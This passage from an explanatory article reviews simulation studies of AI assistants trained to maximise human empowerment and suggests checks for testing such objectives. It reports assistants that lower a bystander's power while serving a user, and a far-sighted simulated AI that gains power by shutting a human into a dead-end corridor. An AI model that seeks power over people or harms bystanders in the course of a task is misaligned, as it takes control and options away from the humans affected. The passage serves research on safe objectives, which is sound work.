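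Another limitation, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge, is that the people are scripted. A real bystander who kept finding an assistant in the way might complain, choose another route or get an assistant of their own. The grids are also so small that three agents have trouble staying out of one another's way. Because of these limits, the true rate of harm could be higher or lower than the measured rate, so I wouldn't apply any of the percentages to real assistants. The experiments do show convincingly that a system can take power from one person without any instruction to, and that how often this happens depends heavily on the system's objective.

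### Training on the sum

When Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 layouts where serving only the user had lowered it, though the user was worse off. In these new layouts, a person had to pick up a key before a goal would count. The bystander also scored significantly more points than with an assistant that served only the user.

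We can't assume the 52% applies to the 400 layouts in the table. Those had no keys, and an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment harmed the bystander in 27% to 56% of them, rather than in 106 out of 110. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the bystander's empowerment rose compared with the random assistant or with the assistant that served only the user. If it was the latter, some bystanders may still have had less empowerment than they would have had with the random assistant.

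Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that accepts this loss to the user may be better aligned with society's values. In one layout they show in detail, both people still did better than with the random assistant. With more people, the assistant would need to know what each of them can do, which Yang and colleagues think may be unrealistic.

### Other simulated groups

Yang and colleagues credit the summed objective to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020). But the "joint empowerment" in that paper is the most information that everybody's actions together can carry about the next state, not a sum of individual figures, so it is much closer to joint power.

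Van der Heiden and colleagues gave artificial agents this quantity as an extra reward while they learned shared tasks. In one task, three agents had to reach three different landmarks without colliding. The extra reward raised their success rate from 80.5% to 95.9% and cut collisions from 53.3% to 13.3%. In another, it cut collisions between three simulated cars at road junctions from 12.7% to 5.6%. The agents do better because they learn to avoid crowding, which leaves them less room to manoeuvre and so lowers the extra reward.

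All of these agents wanted the same thing, so the experiments don't show what happens when one agent can gain at another's expense. Joint power doesn't protect the agent who loses out, since it stayed at 2 bits when the landlord moved Ben's switch into Anna's flat.

Van der Heiden and colleagues also tried a reward for influencing what the other agents do, taken from *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). With this reward, only 61.9% of attempts at the landmark task succeeded and collisions rose to 70.3%, both worse than with the standard training method. A reward for being responsive to the others raised success to 89.9%. The 2018 paper describes an earlier video-game opponent that earned a reward for control over the player's next state and mostly stayed close to the player. These are small experiments with artificial agents, but they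 suggest that a measure which counts control over others can reward a system for getting in people's way.

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied a more direct conflict by putting a simulated human and a simulated AI in a 31-square maze and giving them unrelated goals. For every pair of positions, they calculated the future reward each could expect, averaged over many possible goals, much as in the definition of power that midco and TurnTrout used for games. The human learned its routes while the AI moved at random. The AI then learned the best responses to those routes, and the human had no chance to adapt.

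Positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. The strength of this tendency depended on how far ahead the agents looked and whether they could block each other.

| | They can pass through each other | They can block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The figures are correlations between the human's power and the AI's across positions, where −1 would mean perfect opposition. Blocking brought the short-sighted pair's interests slightly closer, because both did better by keeping their distance, but it set the far-sighted pair further against each other. The far-sighted AI had the most power in the positions where it could shut the human into a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared quite suddenly once the discount factor went above about 0.9, which corresponds to looking roughly ten steps ahead. An estimate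 covering only three steps, like the one Yang and colleagues used, could easily miss such a threat.

The choice of outcomes probably also matters. Harris and simonsdsuo attached rewards to pairs of positions, so the AI's rewards depended on where the human stood. If the rewards had depended only on the AI's own position, the AI might have gained much less from trapping the human. They describe their results as existence proofs based on examples, not as a systematic study.

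In 2026, Shah and colleagues instead simulated a flock in which each agent valued only control over its own heading, and left influence over others to future work. When all 125 agents tried to keep as much of that control as possible, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. Average empowerment stayed well above its level in an ordinary flock, where everyone ends up following everyone else. The flock as a whole no longer went anywhere, but this would look like a success if judged only by the average.

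Heitzig and Potham leave empirical tests of their aggregate to a companion paper. None of the experiments above tests it, because they all use other measures of power. Of these, only the summed objective adds up the power of several simulated people.

### Checks to run

The doorway from the freezing example is small enough to calculate by hand, and it shows what a tester should look for. Suppose the assistant can do nothing, freeze one of the two people, or widen the door so both can go through. The table gives the two people's joint power and four versions of the sum, in bits, with ζ = 2. In the last column, each person's goals specify where both people end up, and the other person again tries half the time.

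| What the assistant does | Joint power | Sum, other waits | Sum, other tries half the time | Sum, worst case | Sum, goals cover both people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.58 | 2 | 1.29 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Freezes one person | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Widens the door | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A tester should recalculate the total under several assumptions about the other people. If we assume the worst, freezing someone raises the sum from 0 to 1, because the other person no longer has a rival. If we assume that the other person waits, widening the door appears to achieve nothing. An assistant that maximised either sum could therefore do harm or fail to do something useful, depending on which actions it had. Harris and simonsdsuo report that, in early tests, their results depended fairly strongly on how the AI behaved while the human was learning. The tester should therefore also recalculate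 the total with the assistant that people will actually face in place of the random one.

Varying the outcomes that count is just as important. When each person's goals cover both people, widening the door lowers the sum from 0.17 to 0, the same as freezing someone, because each person's freedom makes the result less predictable for the other. Shah and colleagues give a larger example from earlier work on flocks. Agents that tried to keep as many different future views open as possible stayed together and lined up, whereas agents that valued control over their own heading split into opposing streams. The two models differ in other ways too, but Shah and colleagues regard the choice of what an agent observes as important.

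Tests should also vary the measure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment, goal-attainment power and a third measure, how much a person's behaviour reveals about their goal. In random one-step worlds with a single human, the three measures agreed on the best state only about half the time, even though their scores were correlated. That disagreement matters more than the correlation for an assistant that always goes for the best state. The number of steps ahead that the measure covers should vary too, because a corridor that looks safe for three steps may be a trap over ten.

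The tester should then compare each sum with joint power. In the table, only the version where the other person tries half the time ranks the three actions in the same order as joint power. If a system chooses an action that raises the sum but lowers joint power, as freezing does in the worst-case column, the tester should find out why before trusting the sum. This comparison is practical in a small world. Two people who can't share a square can stand on a 5 by 5 grid in at most 600 ways, so a computer can list the combinations they can reach.

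Even if the sum agrees with joint power, one person's gain may be cancelling another's loss, so the tester also needs each person's gain or loss in bits, compared with both a random assistant and one that does nothing. Before trying the program on a grid with boxes, it makes sense to check it on cases where we already know the answer. For ten separate lamps, the sum and joint power should both be 10 bits. For Cohen's locked room, with everyone else staying put, the sum should be 10 bits and joint power 3.46 bits.
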